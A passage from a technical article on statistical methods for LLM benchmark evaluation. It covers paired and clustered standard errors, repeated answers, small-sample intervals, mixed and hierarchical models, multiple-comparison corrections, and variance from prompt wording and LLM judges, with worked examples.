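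A second example compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were evaluated on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One run scores higher at every step of the training curve. An unpaired analysis cannot distinguish them. A paired analysis with one answer per task gives a z-score of 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raises it to 3.5. Wang puts the paired data standard error at around a sixth of the prediction standard error, so averaging five results should multiply the z-score by 2.1, to 3.6, which is close to the observed value. Because the weights change between checkpoints, these are not strictly repeated answers, and the higher z-score applies to a stretch of training rather than to one finished model.

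The website for *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* lists a paired standard error of 1.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, with a data component of only 0.22. For the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the figures are 1.5 and 0.25. A data standard error of 0.22 points on 500 tasks implies an interaction variance of about 0.001, while the HumanEval figures imply 0.008 to 0.033. The lower variance means that the two models compared on SWE-bench Verified have almost no strengths or weaknesses of their own and are probably closely related. Data noise could be far larger between models from different developers, so an analyst should be careful about reusing these data standard errors.

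### One difference, four standard errors

The earlier variance components were 0.08 for tasks, 0.05 for the interaction and 0.10 for repeated answers. Suppose two models each answer the same 500 tasks five times. To get the paired standard error, we average each model's five answers to each task, subtract model B's average from model A's, and divide the standard deviation of the 500 differences by √500. This is the same as clustering by task. The task effect cancels in each difference, leaving two interaction terms and the noise in two averages of five answers.

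The last column of the table shows how often a test at the 5% level would find a difference between two models that are equally good on the whole population of tasks.

| Calculation | Variance | Standard error | Rejection rate for new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 2 · (0.05 + 0.10/5)/500 = 0.00028 | 0.0167 | 5% |
| Unpaired | 2 · (0.08 + 0.05 + 0.10/5)/500 = 0.00060 | 0.0245 | 0.4% |
| All answers independent | 2 · (0.08 + 0.05 + 0.10)/2,500 = 0.000184 | 0.0136 | 11% |
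| Tasks fixed | 2 · 0.10/2,500 = 0.00008 | 0.0089 | 29% |

The standard error for fixed tasks applies to the narrower claim that one model does better on these 500 tasks. If model A scores 3 points higher, the z-score is 3.4 for that claim and 1.8 for the broader claim that it does better on tasks like these, so only the narrower claim is significant. Pairing doesn't change the standard error for fixed tasks, because the only remaining noise is in the answers, which are independent.

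Treating all 5,000 answers as independent involves two mistakes, which work in opposite directions. The first is to ignore that each model answers the same task five times. Its answers share the task effect and the interaction, so 2,500 answers contain only 500 draws of each. This adds 2 · (0.08 + 0.05) · (1/500 − 1/2,500) = 0.000416 to the variance. The second is to ignore that both models face the same tasks, which removes 2 · 0.08/500 = 0.00032. The correct variance is

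0.000184 + 0.000416 − 0.00032 = 0.00028

Repeated answers from one model to the same task make the estimated difference between two models less precise than independent answers would, while giving both models the same tasks makes it more precise. With these components, the two effects would balance at 1 + 0.08/0.05 = 2.6 answers per task. An analyst who assumes independence therefore gets a standard error that is too large with one or two answers per task and too small with three or more.

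### Why two-way clustering gives a negative variance

The scores share models as well as tasks, so an analyst might reach for two-way clustering. Here it fails completely. The regression has a term for each model, and the estimated difference is the gap between the two terms. The formula of Cameron and colleagues then needs three variances:

1. Clustered by model. Each residual is a score minus that model's own average, so the 2,500 residuals of a model sum to exactly zero. Both clusters contribute nothing, and V(model) = 0.
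2. Clustered by task. On each task, the sum is model A's average residual minus model B's. The result is the paired variance, 0.00028.
3. Clustered by cell. Each model's average residual on a task is squared on its own, so nothing cancels. The result is the unpaired variance, 0.00060.

Putting them together gives

V(two-way) = 0 + 0.00028 − 0.00060 = −0.00032

Miller shows that the paired variance equals the unpaired variance minus 2·Cov(x(A), x(B))/n, where the covariance measures how far the same questions are hard for both models. The two-way variance is therefore the paired variance minus the unpaired variance, or −2·Cov(x(A), x(B))/n. It is negative whenever the two models tend to fail the same tasks, as almost any two models do. This follows from the algebra, whereas the negative variances in the degenerate tables described earlier arose by chance. Collecting more answers does not change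 the two-way variance, and adding tasks only brings it closer to zero.

Some mistakes and repairs hide the problem. If an analyst uses White's variance as the third term, which is correct only with one answer per cell, the total is 0.00028 − 0.000184 = 0.000096. The standard error is then 0.0098, which looks plausible but is about 40% too small. Setting negative eigenvalues to zero is worse. If the regression has one constant per model, the standard error of the difference becomes zero. If it has a common constant and a term for the difference, the standard error is 0.0031, and a gap of one percentage point would look highly significant. Taking the largest of the three standard errors gives the right answer, 0.0167, because it keeps only the clustering by task.

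Two models give only one difference, so this table cannot show how much such differences vary. A claim about these two models does not require that information, and clustering by task is correct. But no standard error calculated from this table can support a claim about two ways of building models, because it includes only one example of each.

### Tasks that come in groups

When tasks share a source, standard errors should be clustered by source. For two models, Miller sums the differences between their scores within each source before squaring. Repeated answers need no further adjustment, because each answer belongs to one task and each task belongs to one source.

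The effect of tasks sharing a source varies widely between benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compares problem templates in GSM-Symbolic with code repositories in SWE-bench Verified. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each grade-school maths problem from a template, and for the small maths model Qiu tested, about three quarters of the variance in success lay between templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In SWE-bench Verified, where tasks come from 12 repositories, the median correlation between tasks from the same repository was only 0.034.

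A small correlation can still matter when groups are large. With 500 tasks in 12 repositories of equal size, Moulton's factor would be 1 + 0.034 × 40.7, or 2.4. The standard error for new repositories would then be about 1.5 times the simple one. The companion website to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* notes that SWE-bench might need such a correction, but the site doesn't apply one. The correction is probably smaller for a paired difference, because subtracting two models' scores cancels the task difficulty they share. When Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the median correlation fell to 0.012.

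Clustering by source is also unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu resampled whole templates from the evaluated problems, which is the bootstrap version of clustering, and checked how often 95% intervals for one model's score contained its score on the full pool of problems. Coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. With two repositories of 20 tasks each it was 53%, and with a single repository it was zero, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu's solution is to estimate the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiply the simple standard error by the square root of Moulton's factor. With ten templates, coverage rose from 54% with the simple standard error to 93% with the adjusted one. For the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, adjusted coverage reached only 76%.

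Some groupings of tasks don't call for clustering, even when the correlation is high. Qiu grouped the MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty level and found a correlation of 0.40. But a new version of the benchmark would presumably have the same mix of subjects and levels. When Qiu held that mix constant across draws, the simple intervals covered the true score 99% of the time.

### What more answers can buy

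Zhou and colleagues express the limit on what repeated answers can do as a ceiling: compared with one run, infinitely many runs can divide the variance of a model's score by at most

1 + (prediction variance)/(data variance)

On their 99 programming problems, the correlation between two runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across 14 models with consistent settings. Repeated runs can reduce the variance of a model's average score by at most a factor of 1 divided by that correlation, which ranged from 1.71 to 1.05. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by 23% for the noisiest model and 2% for the steadiest. In *L2-Bench*, differences between tasks also accounted for most of the variance in scores (85% to 92%).

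Zhou and colleagues' ceiling is consistent with Wang's finding that averaging makes comparisons much more precise, because the ceiling applies to the score of one model. In a paired difference, shared difficulty cancels, so data noise is smaller and prediction noise makes up more of the total. In the worked example, the ceiling is 1 + 0.10/0.13 = 1.8 for one model's score and 1 + 0.10/0.05 = 3 for the difference.

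| Answers per task | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0214 | 0.0245 |
| 5 | 0.0173 | 0.0167 |
| Unlimited | 0.0161 | 0.0141 |

Repeated runs can reduce the values in the first column by at most 25% and those in the second by at most 42%. An evaluator who decides from single-model intervals that repeated runs are not useful may therefore be wrong when comparing two models.

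New tasks are still better, if they are available. The 2,500 answers that each model gives in the example would yield a standard error of 0.0110 if they were spread over 2,500 tasks, compared with 0.0167 for 500 tasks. Miller's formula for planning gives the number of tasks needed to detect a true difference δ in 80% of studies with a 5% test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (paired data variance + paired prediction variance/K)/δ²

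where K is the number of answers per task from each model. For a difference of 3 points and the example's components, that means about 2,620 tasks with one answer, 1,220 with five and 870 with unlimited answers. The choice then depends on costs. For a single score, Zhou and colleagues estimate that a second run starts to pay when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and that five runs are optimal when it costs 70 to 90. Hard problems with reliable checks can easily cost that much.

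Two or three runs also make it possible to estimate the standard error for fixed tasks, which depends only on the answer noise. The standard error for new tasks can be estimated from one answer per task. Estimating data noise requires a correction, because the variance of observed task averages still contains 1/K of the prediction variance. In the example, the paired differences have variance 0.14, of which 0.04 comes from the answers, so treating all of it as data noise would overstate the true 0.10 by 40%. On MATH-500 with five answers per question, Wang found that skipping the correction caused errors of around 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

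The opposite mistake is to count answer noise twice. *L2-Bench* computes its standard error by adding a within-task variance to the variance of the task averages. If these are the plain observed averages, as the description suggests, their variance already includes the answer noise, and the standard error is 4% to 8% too large. Zhou and colleagues' bootstrap has the same flaw because it resamples problems and then runs within problems. They checked it for single scores and found intervals at most 4.8% too wide. The excess is larger in a comparison of two models, where it would be 11% with the example's components and 34% with no interaction. Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking at the 95% level, and a bootstrap that resampled only problems might have separated one or two more.

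Their simulations show why an evaluator should still resample problems or cluster by problem. For data resembling one of the tested models, a nominal 95% interval contained the model's expected score on new problems 67% of the time when it pooled all runs, 35% when it treated the problems as fixed, and 95% when it clustered by problem. The open-source framework Inspect already calculates standard errors correctly from repeated answers, according to Anthropic, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples all answers to a question together.

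In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 maths problems, at a temperature of 0.7 rather than Zhou and colleagues' 0.3. Correlations between runs were lower, from 0.48 to 0.86. They report that the standard error fell by only 5% from one run to three. That figure is hard to interpret because they calculated it from the spread between runs, which measures noise on fixed problems, and averaging three independent runs should reduce that noise by 42%. For new problems, the typical correlation of 0.70 implies that the standard error falls by 11%.

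They also found that 10 of 12 single-run rankings ordered at least one pair of models differently from the ranking based on all three runs. Each ranking contains 28 pairs, some of them nearly tied, so a difference in at least one pair is not very alarming. The finding also applies only to the models' order on these 105 problems.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove answer noise instead of averaging repeated answers. For example, if a model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the prediction variance disappears. But the model now gets each question either always right or always wrong, which raises the data variance to 1/4. The total is the same as before with one answer per question, and averaging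 repeated answers can no longer reduce it. When a model answers in a single token, Miller suggests using the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the answer noise without changing the model's behaviour.

An evaluator who averages many answers is also choosing to measure expected accuracy. Wang gives the case of one model that is right 60% of the time on every question and another that is right 90% of the time. Their expected accuracies differ by 30 percentage points, but both would score 100% if each submitted its most common answer out of many. In another case, one model has a 10% chance of solving each question, while a second always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, the first would solve every question and the second would still solve only half.

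### When there are too few tasks

All of these standard errors rely on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies when there are a reasonable number of independent tasks. Many agent and expert-level benchmarks have fewer than a hundred. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks, and using the ordinary bootstrap instead did not help.

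The approximation is worst near 0% and 100%. A model that solves 19 of 20 tasks gets an interval from 85% to 105%. If it solves all 20, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements for a single score on independent questions. One is the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy p, n questions and z = 1.96 is

( p + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

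The other is a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. After 20 successes in 20 tasks, both intervals run from about 84% to 100%.

When there were few questions, clustered and paired standard errors also gave too little coverage. Only Bayesian intervals based on a model of the clustering or pairing came close to the target coverage throughout. For clusters, that model gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate. It would also suit repeated answers, with each task as a group.

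The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian intervals, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same distributions that the intervals used as priors. This guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. Their tests with accuracies from other distributions are more persuasive, and in those the Bayesian intervals generally still covered at least as well as the normal ones.

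In a paired comparison with one answer per task, only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which model is better, and these can be a small share of the total. Suppose that on 40 tasks model A solves five that B fails, and B solves none that A fails. The difference is 12.5 points with a paired standard error of 5.3, so z is 2.4 and the p-value is 0.018. The sign test uses only the five tasks on which the models differ. If each were equally likely to favour either model, all five would favour the same one with probability 2 · (1/2)⁵, so the p-value is 0.0625. Wang shows that the two methods agree when the models differ on many tasks, but five is too few, and here only the first p-value is below 5%.

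Bowyer and colleagues do not give a minimum number of tasks for the normal approximation to be safe, because the number depends on the accuracy, the clustering and the quantity of interest.

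## Many models on one task set, and mixed models

Six models make 15 pairs, and a mixed model can analyse all of them in one regression. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, from August 2026, does this for six open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters: three from Mistral, two from the Yi family and one Qwen model. All six answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%, so the order was far from obvious. For model m and question i in subject c, the regression is

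score(m, i) = μ + α(m) + S(c) + Q(i) + e(m, i)

The model effects α are fixed because the claims concern these six models. The subject effects S and question effects Q are random draws with estimated variances. The residual e contains everything else, including the interaction between model and question, which can't be estimated separately because each model answered each question once.

With two models, this regression gives the paired standard error. S and Q cancel when we subtract one model's score from the other's, so the estimated gap is the average difference, with variance 2σ²/n for a residual variance σ² and n questions. Let d(i) be the difference on question i. The fitted residuals on that question are plus and minus half of d(i) − d̄, so the residual sum of squares is half of Σ(d(i) − d̄)². Dividing by n − 1 gives σ̂² = Var(d)/2, and therefore

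SE = √(2σ̂²/n) = √(Var(d)/n)

This holds as long as the estimated question variance is above zero.

### A missing term for questions

The study's first fit had a random term for subject but none for question, and it gave a standard error of .0157 for the difference between two models. Adding the question term reduced this to .0130, close to the .0128 from a paired test of the best model against the worst. The estimated variances explain the reduction.

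| Random terms | Subject | Question | Residual | SE of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.1943 | .0161 |
| Subject | 0.0110 | – | 0.1834 | .0157 |
| Subject and question | 0.0106 | 0.0572 | 0.1265 | .0130 |

Difficulty that all models share cancels from the differences between their scores, whether or not the regression has a term for it. But the software calculates the standard error from the residual variance, which includes the variance of any missing term. Subjects account for only 5% of the total variance and questions for 29%, so a subject term alone removes very little. The study attributes this to subjects being crossed with models, but questions are crossed with models too. Its practical advice is still sound. If the standard error of a difference is close to the unpaired value, the regression probably lacks the term that pairs the scores.

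The study also presents the mixed model as a generalization of the clustered standard error for paired differences, which is true only if no AI model is relatively better at some subjects than at others. The subject effect S cancels from every difference, so the mixed model assumes that differences on two law questions are unrelated. Clustering by subject would allow for an AI model that is unusually good at law. This omission does no harm if new questions would come from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions. If questions are instead grouped by reading passage, and a new benchmark would have new passages, it could make the standard error too small.

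### Fifteen comparisons at once

Without correction, 5 of the 15 paired tests were significant at the 5% level, but running 15 tests raises the chance of at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .0033 here. Holm's correction applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, .05/14 to the next, .05/13 to the third and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Three of the five differences remained significant under either correction.

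| Pair (better model first) | Gap in points | Paired p | Mixed-model p | Mixed-model p, Tukey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1, Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 5.3 | <.001 | <.001 | <.001 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2, Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 4.0 | .001 | .002 | .025 |
| Mistral v0.1, Yi-6B | 3.8 | .003 | .0034 | .040 |
| Mistral v0.1, Qwen1.5 Chat | 3.7 | .009 | .005 | .053 |
| Yi-6B-Chat, Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 3.3 | .010 | .010 | .105 |

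With the mixed model's p-values, the third pair (p = .0034) just misses the Bonferroni threshold, and the study presents this as an example of how fragile a borderline ranking can be. The near miss is a reason to prefer Holm's correction, which has a threshold of .0038 for this pair and so counts it as significant. Tukey's correction, which is designed for comparing all pairs of averages, also finds three significant pairs.

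To measure the effect of not correcting for multiple comparisons, the study simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, 2,000 times. Tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference 19.2% of the time without correction and 4.2% with a Bonferroni correction. Six independent uncorrected tests would have found at least one 26% of the time. The simulated rate is lower because the pairs overlap, so a model with a lucky score looks better than all three others at once. With six equal models, the uncorrected rate would be about 37% under normal theory.

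An evaluator can also start with a single F test of whether all the models perform equally well. This test gave p = .0005 when the analysis accounted for shared questions and p = .013 when it ignored them. An evaluator who planned only one comparison, such as a new model against its predecessor, does not need to correct for the other 14 pairs.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

The regression above treats right-or-wrong scores as continuous. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) instead describes the probability p of a correct answer, usually on the log-odds scale. In its simplest form, it is

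log( p/(1 − p) ) = ability(m) + Q(i)

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted GLMMs to the answers of 22 frontier models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), their report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. In a GLMM, benchmark accuracy is the average of p over the benchmark's own questions, while generalized accuracy is the average of p over the assumed distribution of Q.

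Averaging over questions changes the accuracy. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and the question effects are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The model is right 73% of the time on a question of average difficulty, but its accuracy over all questions is only 65%, because hard questions lower its accuracy more than easy ones raise it. With a different distribution of difficulty, the same ability would give a different accuracy.

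NIST compared 95% intervals for GPQA-Diamond from three methods. One is the simple average with the usual standard error across questions. Another, which NIST calls "regression-free", also uses averages but takes repeated answers into account.

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, and the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid, and much narrower | Valid, and narrower |
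| GLMM | Not compared | Narrowest, with more assumptions |

The accuracy estimates themselves were similar. In the MMLU-Pro study, a linear mixed model on a complete table was no more precise on average than the paired tests, which suggests that the GLMM's extra precision comes from its further assumptions. NIST makes its claim for "well specified" GLMMs and supports it with both simulated and real data. The simulations matter because a narrow interval is useful only if it still covers the true generalized accuracy 95% of the time, and nobody knows that accuracy for a real model.

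A GLMM also provides information that a standard error leaves out. A set of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on word problems about small tables than on questions about whether an argument is valid, but their performance varied more from question to question. Repeated answers would therefore improve precision more on the logic questions, and new questions would improve it more on the table problems. The GLMM's estimates of question difficulty can also expose flaws in a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

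### What priors supply when data are few

Some benchmarks have too few questions for separate averages to mean much. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three. A hierarchical model improves such estimates by "partial pooling", which moves each category's estimate towards the overall average:

estimate = w · (own average) + (1 − w) · (overall average), with w = τ²/(τ² + v)

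Here v is the sampling variance of the category's own average and τ is the standard deviation of true performance across categories, both on the log-odds scale. A category with few answers has a large v, so its estimate moves further toward the overall average. A Bayesian model also needs a prior for τ, which is a distribution over its plausible values before seeing the data.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, with software to fit it, and recommends it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In the paper's first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Each domain has its own log-odds of success, drawn from a normal distribution, and the prior for τ is half-normal with scale 0.1.

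The choice of scale is far from neutral. Near 50% accuracy, a log-odds difference of 0.1 is only 2.5 percentage points, so the prior expects the domains to be almost equal. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. With thousands of answers, the data overruled the prior. With 20 answers per domain, v would be about 0.2 near 50% accuracy, and these are the weights that each domain's own data would get:

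| Standard deviation between domains, τ | Weight on the domain's own average |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 1.0 | 83% |

With dozens of domains, the data show which row is realistic. Two domains provide very little information about τ, so the estimate of τ depends mostly on the prior. With this prior, the two domain estimates would end up close together even if the domains differed as much as coding and reasoning did here. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative and argue that an explicit assumption is at least open to criticism. They also recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which would reveal this problem.

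Their second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The statistical model has terms for the language model, domain and benchmark, but none for the question, so it ignores the pairing of their answers by question, as the subject-only fit did on MMLU-Pro. It led to the same conclusions as unpaired t-tests.

The third example is better suited to the method. It covers four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for agents, with 10 repeats per task and several levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks were either always or never solved, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each combination of language model, task and effort its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. This in effect adds the interaction, and the resulting statistical model predicted the data better than one without it. They also conclude that effort matters, because this statistical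 model predicted better than one that left effort out. But the one without effort also lacked the Beta distribution, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

In the same example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 ran at only one level of effort, so the data contain no information about how effort affects them. The analysis still produced estimates for both, near zero and with intervals that included zero, because the prior has a mean of zero. These intervals are not evidence that effort has no effect. Hardy and colleagues used similar priors for their agent leaderboards, where many combinations of model and scaffold are missing. They warn that priors can produce estimates for these combinations but cannot make up for the missing comparisons.

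The framework's rule for equivalence has a related weakness. It counts two models as equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies inside the other's. Suppose one model solves 10 of 20 tasks and another solves 600 of 1,000. The second model's interval, about 57% to 63%, lies inside the first's, about 30% to 70%, but their true success rates could easily differ by 20 points.

Luettgau and colleagues also claim that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything simultaneously. That reason is insufficient, since the MMLU-Pro regression does the same and its p-values still need correcting. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives a better reason, which is partial pooling. A correction keeps the estimated differences and widens their intervals, whereas pooling moves the estimates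 towards each other. Pooling moves them most when the groups barely differ, which is also when false findings are most likely.

Pooling does not limit the chance of any false finding to 5%, so an evaluator who wants that limit still needs a correction such as Bonferroni. In the MMLU-Pro data, the F statistic is 4.45, so noise accounts for about 1/4.45, or 22%, of the variance between the six averages. If we treat the models as draws from a normal distribution and ignore the uncertainty in its variance, pooling shrinks all differences by 22% and their standard errors by 12%, which lowers the z-scores by 12%. All five differences that were significant without correction still have 95% intervals that exclude zero.

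### Mixed models or cluster-robust errors

A mixed model gains precision from its assumptions. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, compared it with ordinary regression using cluster-robust standard errors. They simulated data on pairs of units, such as countries, where each unit appears in many pairs. When the errors came from normal random effects, as the mixed model assumes, its estimates were considerably more precise than the regression's, and its standard errors were correct. When they fitted a straight line to a mildly curved relationship, the mixed model's standard errors were much too small, while the cluster-robust ones remained valid for the best straight-line approximation. An evaluator who fits a straight line to scores against the logarithm of training compute with a mixed model takes the same risk.

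Mixed models also work well when some AI models have not attempted every task. If strong models attempted only the hard tasks, their raw averages would be misleading. A random task effect corrects for this, as would a separate constant for each task. The estimated variances also help plan the next evaluation.

The mixed model assumes equal variances and equal correlations, so it gave all 15 pairs of models in the MMLU-Pro results the same standard error, .0130, while the paired standard errors ranged from .0113 to .0140. The square of .0130 is the average of the squared paired values. The shared value is 15% too large for Yi-6B and its chat version, which tend to answer the same questions correctly, and 7% too small for Qwen1.5 and Mistral v0.1. Errors of this size hardly matter here, but they could on a leaderboard that includes both closely related and unrelated models. The Moulton-type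 correction makes the same assumptions, and unequal variances caused it to fail in the earlier simulations.

Missing interactions are more dangerous. Psychologists call the relevant term a "random slope", because it lets the size of an effect vary from one task to the next. In a comparison of two models, it is the interaction between model and task. With one answer per task the interaction is part of the residual, and the standard error is right without a separate term. With repeated answers, a regression that has only a task effect treats the repeats as new evidence about the interaction. Using the earlier variance components, with 500 tasks, the results are:

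| Answers per task | Correct standard error | Without the interaction term | Rejection rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .0245 | .0245 | 5% |
| 5 | .0167 | .0101 | 24% |
| 10 | .0155 | .0071 | 37% |

*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* reports the same pattern in simulated psychology experiments. As the number of repetitions rose from 4 to 8 to 16, tests without random slopes rejected a true null hypothesis 6.9%, 12.4% and 19.7% of the time. Including all the slopes kept the rates between 4.6% and 6.2%. Leaving out only the one slope that mattered was even worse than leaving out all of them. Clustering by task avoids the problem because it allows any correlation between scores on the same task.

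*Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* (2024) compared mixed models with generalized estimating equations, a regression method that uses cluster-robust standard errors, for medical trials that randomize whole clinics. Both methods tested whether a treatment works better for some patients than for others. In one set of simulations, mixed models with the wrong correlation structure rejected a true null hypothesis 13.8% to 44.9% of the time, and generalized estimating equations did so 6.7% to 12.3% of the time. A mixed model with a more flexible structure stayed close to 5%, so a mixed model with the right terms can outperform the robust method.

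But including every possible random term can make a real effect harder to detect. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions. When the effect of the condition did not vary between people or items, models with more random terms were less likely to detect it. They recommend starting with all the terms and removing those that the data do not support, using a significance threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.05 so that real terms are more likely to stay.

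Small variances are also hard to estimate. A variance estimate is the observed variation between groups minus the variation expected from noise, and when the difference is negative, the software reports zero. *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability Analysis* (2026) found that this happened in 52% to 57% of simulated data sets in which the true variance was zero, where an estimate of zero is correct. When the true variance is small but positive, an estimate of zero is harmful because the regression then ignores the grouping. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 equally large code repositories, and tasks from the same repository have a correlation of 0.012. The correct standard error for new repositories is 1.2 times the simple one, but in about 23% of such benchmarks the estimated repository variance would be zero. In an early version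 of the MMLU-Pro study's simulations, one fit estimated both variances as zero, so the clustering disappeared from the results.

Right-or-wrong scores add the opposite problem, infinite estimates. On the log-odds scale, a model that solves every task has an infinite estimated ability. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022), in *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, add a penalty that keeps abilities finite and variances away from both zero and infinity. The penalty becomes negligible in large samples. A prior has a similar effect. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) cites simulations in which Bayesian fits were up to 82 times more likely to converge than conventional ones. Aronow and colleagues tried to fit a conventional model with three random effects to real data, 39,988 yearly observations of pairs of countries,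 but it failed to converge after days on a computing cluster. The cluster-robust standard errors were easy to calculate.

For two named models and a complete set of tasks, the paired standard error needs none of these assumptions, and a mixed model adds little. A mixed model is more useful for sparse leaderboards, for benchmarks with many small categories and for estimating where the variance comes from. An evaluator who uses one can also calculate cluster-robust standard errors as a check. Aronow and colleagues suggest treating a clear disagreement between the two as a sign that the mixed model is wrong, and using the random-effects estimates if there is little sign of that. With a dozen clusters, though, the robust standard error is too noisy for agreement to be very reassuring.

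## Prompts, judges and training seeds as further shared sources of error

An evaluator can use 500 tasks but only one prompt wording, one judge and one training run of each model. If the judge is lenient, it is lenient on all 500 tasks, so adding tasks does not average out the error. The evaluator also can't detect the error from the scores, because with only one judge there is no variation between judges to measure.

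### A variance for each part of the pipeline

Solomon Messing's April 2026 study, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives each of these sources its own term. A judge here is a language model that grades answers. The score for task i under wording v, temperature h and judge m, on repeat r, is

score = μ + T(i) + P(v) + H(h) + J(m) + TP(i,v) + TH(i,h) + PH(v,h) + TJ(i,m) + PJ(v,m) + c(i,v,h,m) + e(i,v,h,m,r)

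The terms with two letters are interactions. For example, TJ represents a judge's unusual strictness on particular tasks. The term c combines all higher interactions, and e is the noise between repeats. Only tasks, wordings and repeats are random. When an answer key replaces the judge, m stands for the tested model.

The decomposition assumes that the random parts are independent with mean zero, and that interactions of three or more indexes matter only as noise. It also assumes that wordings are exchangeable, which requires them to keep the same task, answer format and scoring. With N tasks, V wordings, M judges and R repeats at one temperature, the variance of the average is

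(σ²(T) + σ²(TH))/N + (σ²(P) + σ²(PH))/V + σ²(J)/M + σ²(TP)/(NV) + σ²(TJ)/(NM) + σ²(PJ)/(VM) + σ²(c)/(NVM) + σ²(e)/(NVMR)

| Component | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Task | More tasks |
| Wording | More wordings |
| Task and wording | More tasks or more wordings |
| Judge | More judges |
| Task and judge | More tasks or more judges |
| Wording and judge | More wordings or more judges |
| Noise between repeats | More of anything, including repeats |
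| Choice of model, temperature or scoring method | Nothing within one design |

The regression treats judges as fixed, but the interval includes the judge term σ²(J)/M, as if the judges were a sample. Messing acknowledges that this makes the interval too wide for a claim about the judges used, with coverage of 99% to 100% in simulations.

### Where the variance was

The first application uses AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models' responses are safe. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models to 36 user prompts. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and differences between tasks in the same hazard category made up 20.8%. Interactions between judges and tasks added 16.7%, and interactions between judges and the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. The wording alone added less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings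 instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many ratings. The full design of five wordings, three judges and eight repeats takes 120 times as many ratings as one judge with one wording, and cuts the standard error by only another 5%. The decomposition counts the 141 responses as separate tasks, although they share 36 user prompts, so it probably understates the variance from tasks.

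On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, tasks accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all the terms involving prompt wording accounted for 2.7% together. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they gave one. Messing excluded this wording because it broke the required answer format. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. An evaluator therefore has to decide which wordings are equivalent before measuring how much wording matters.

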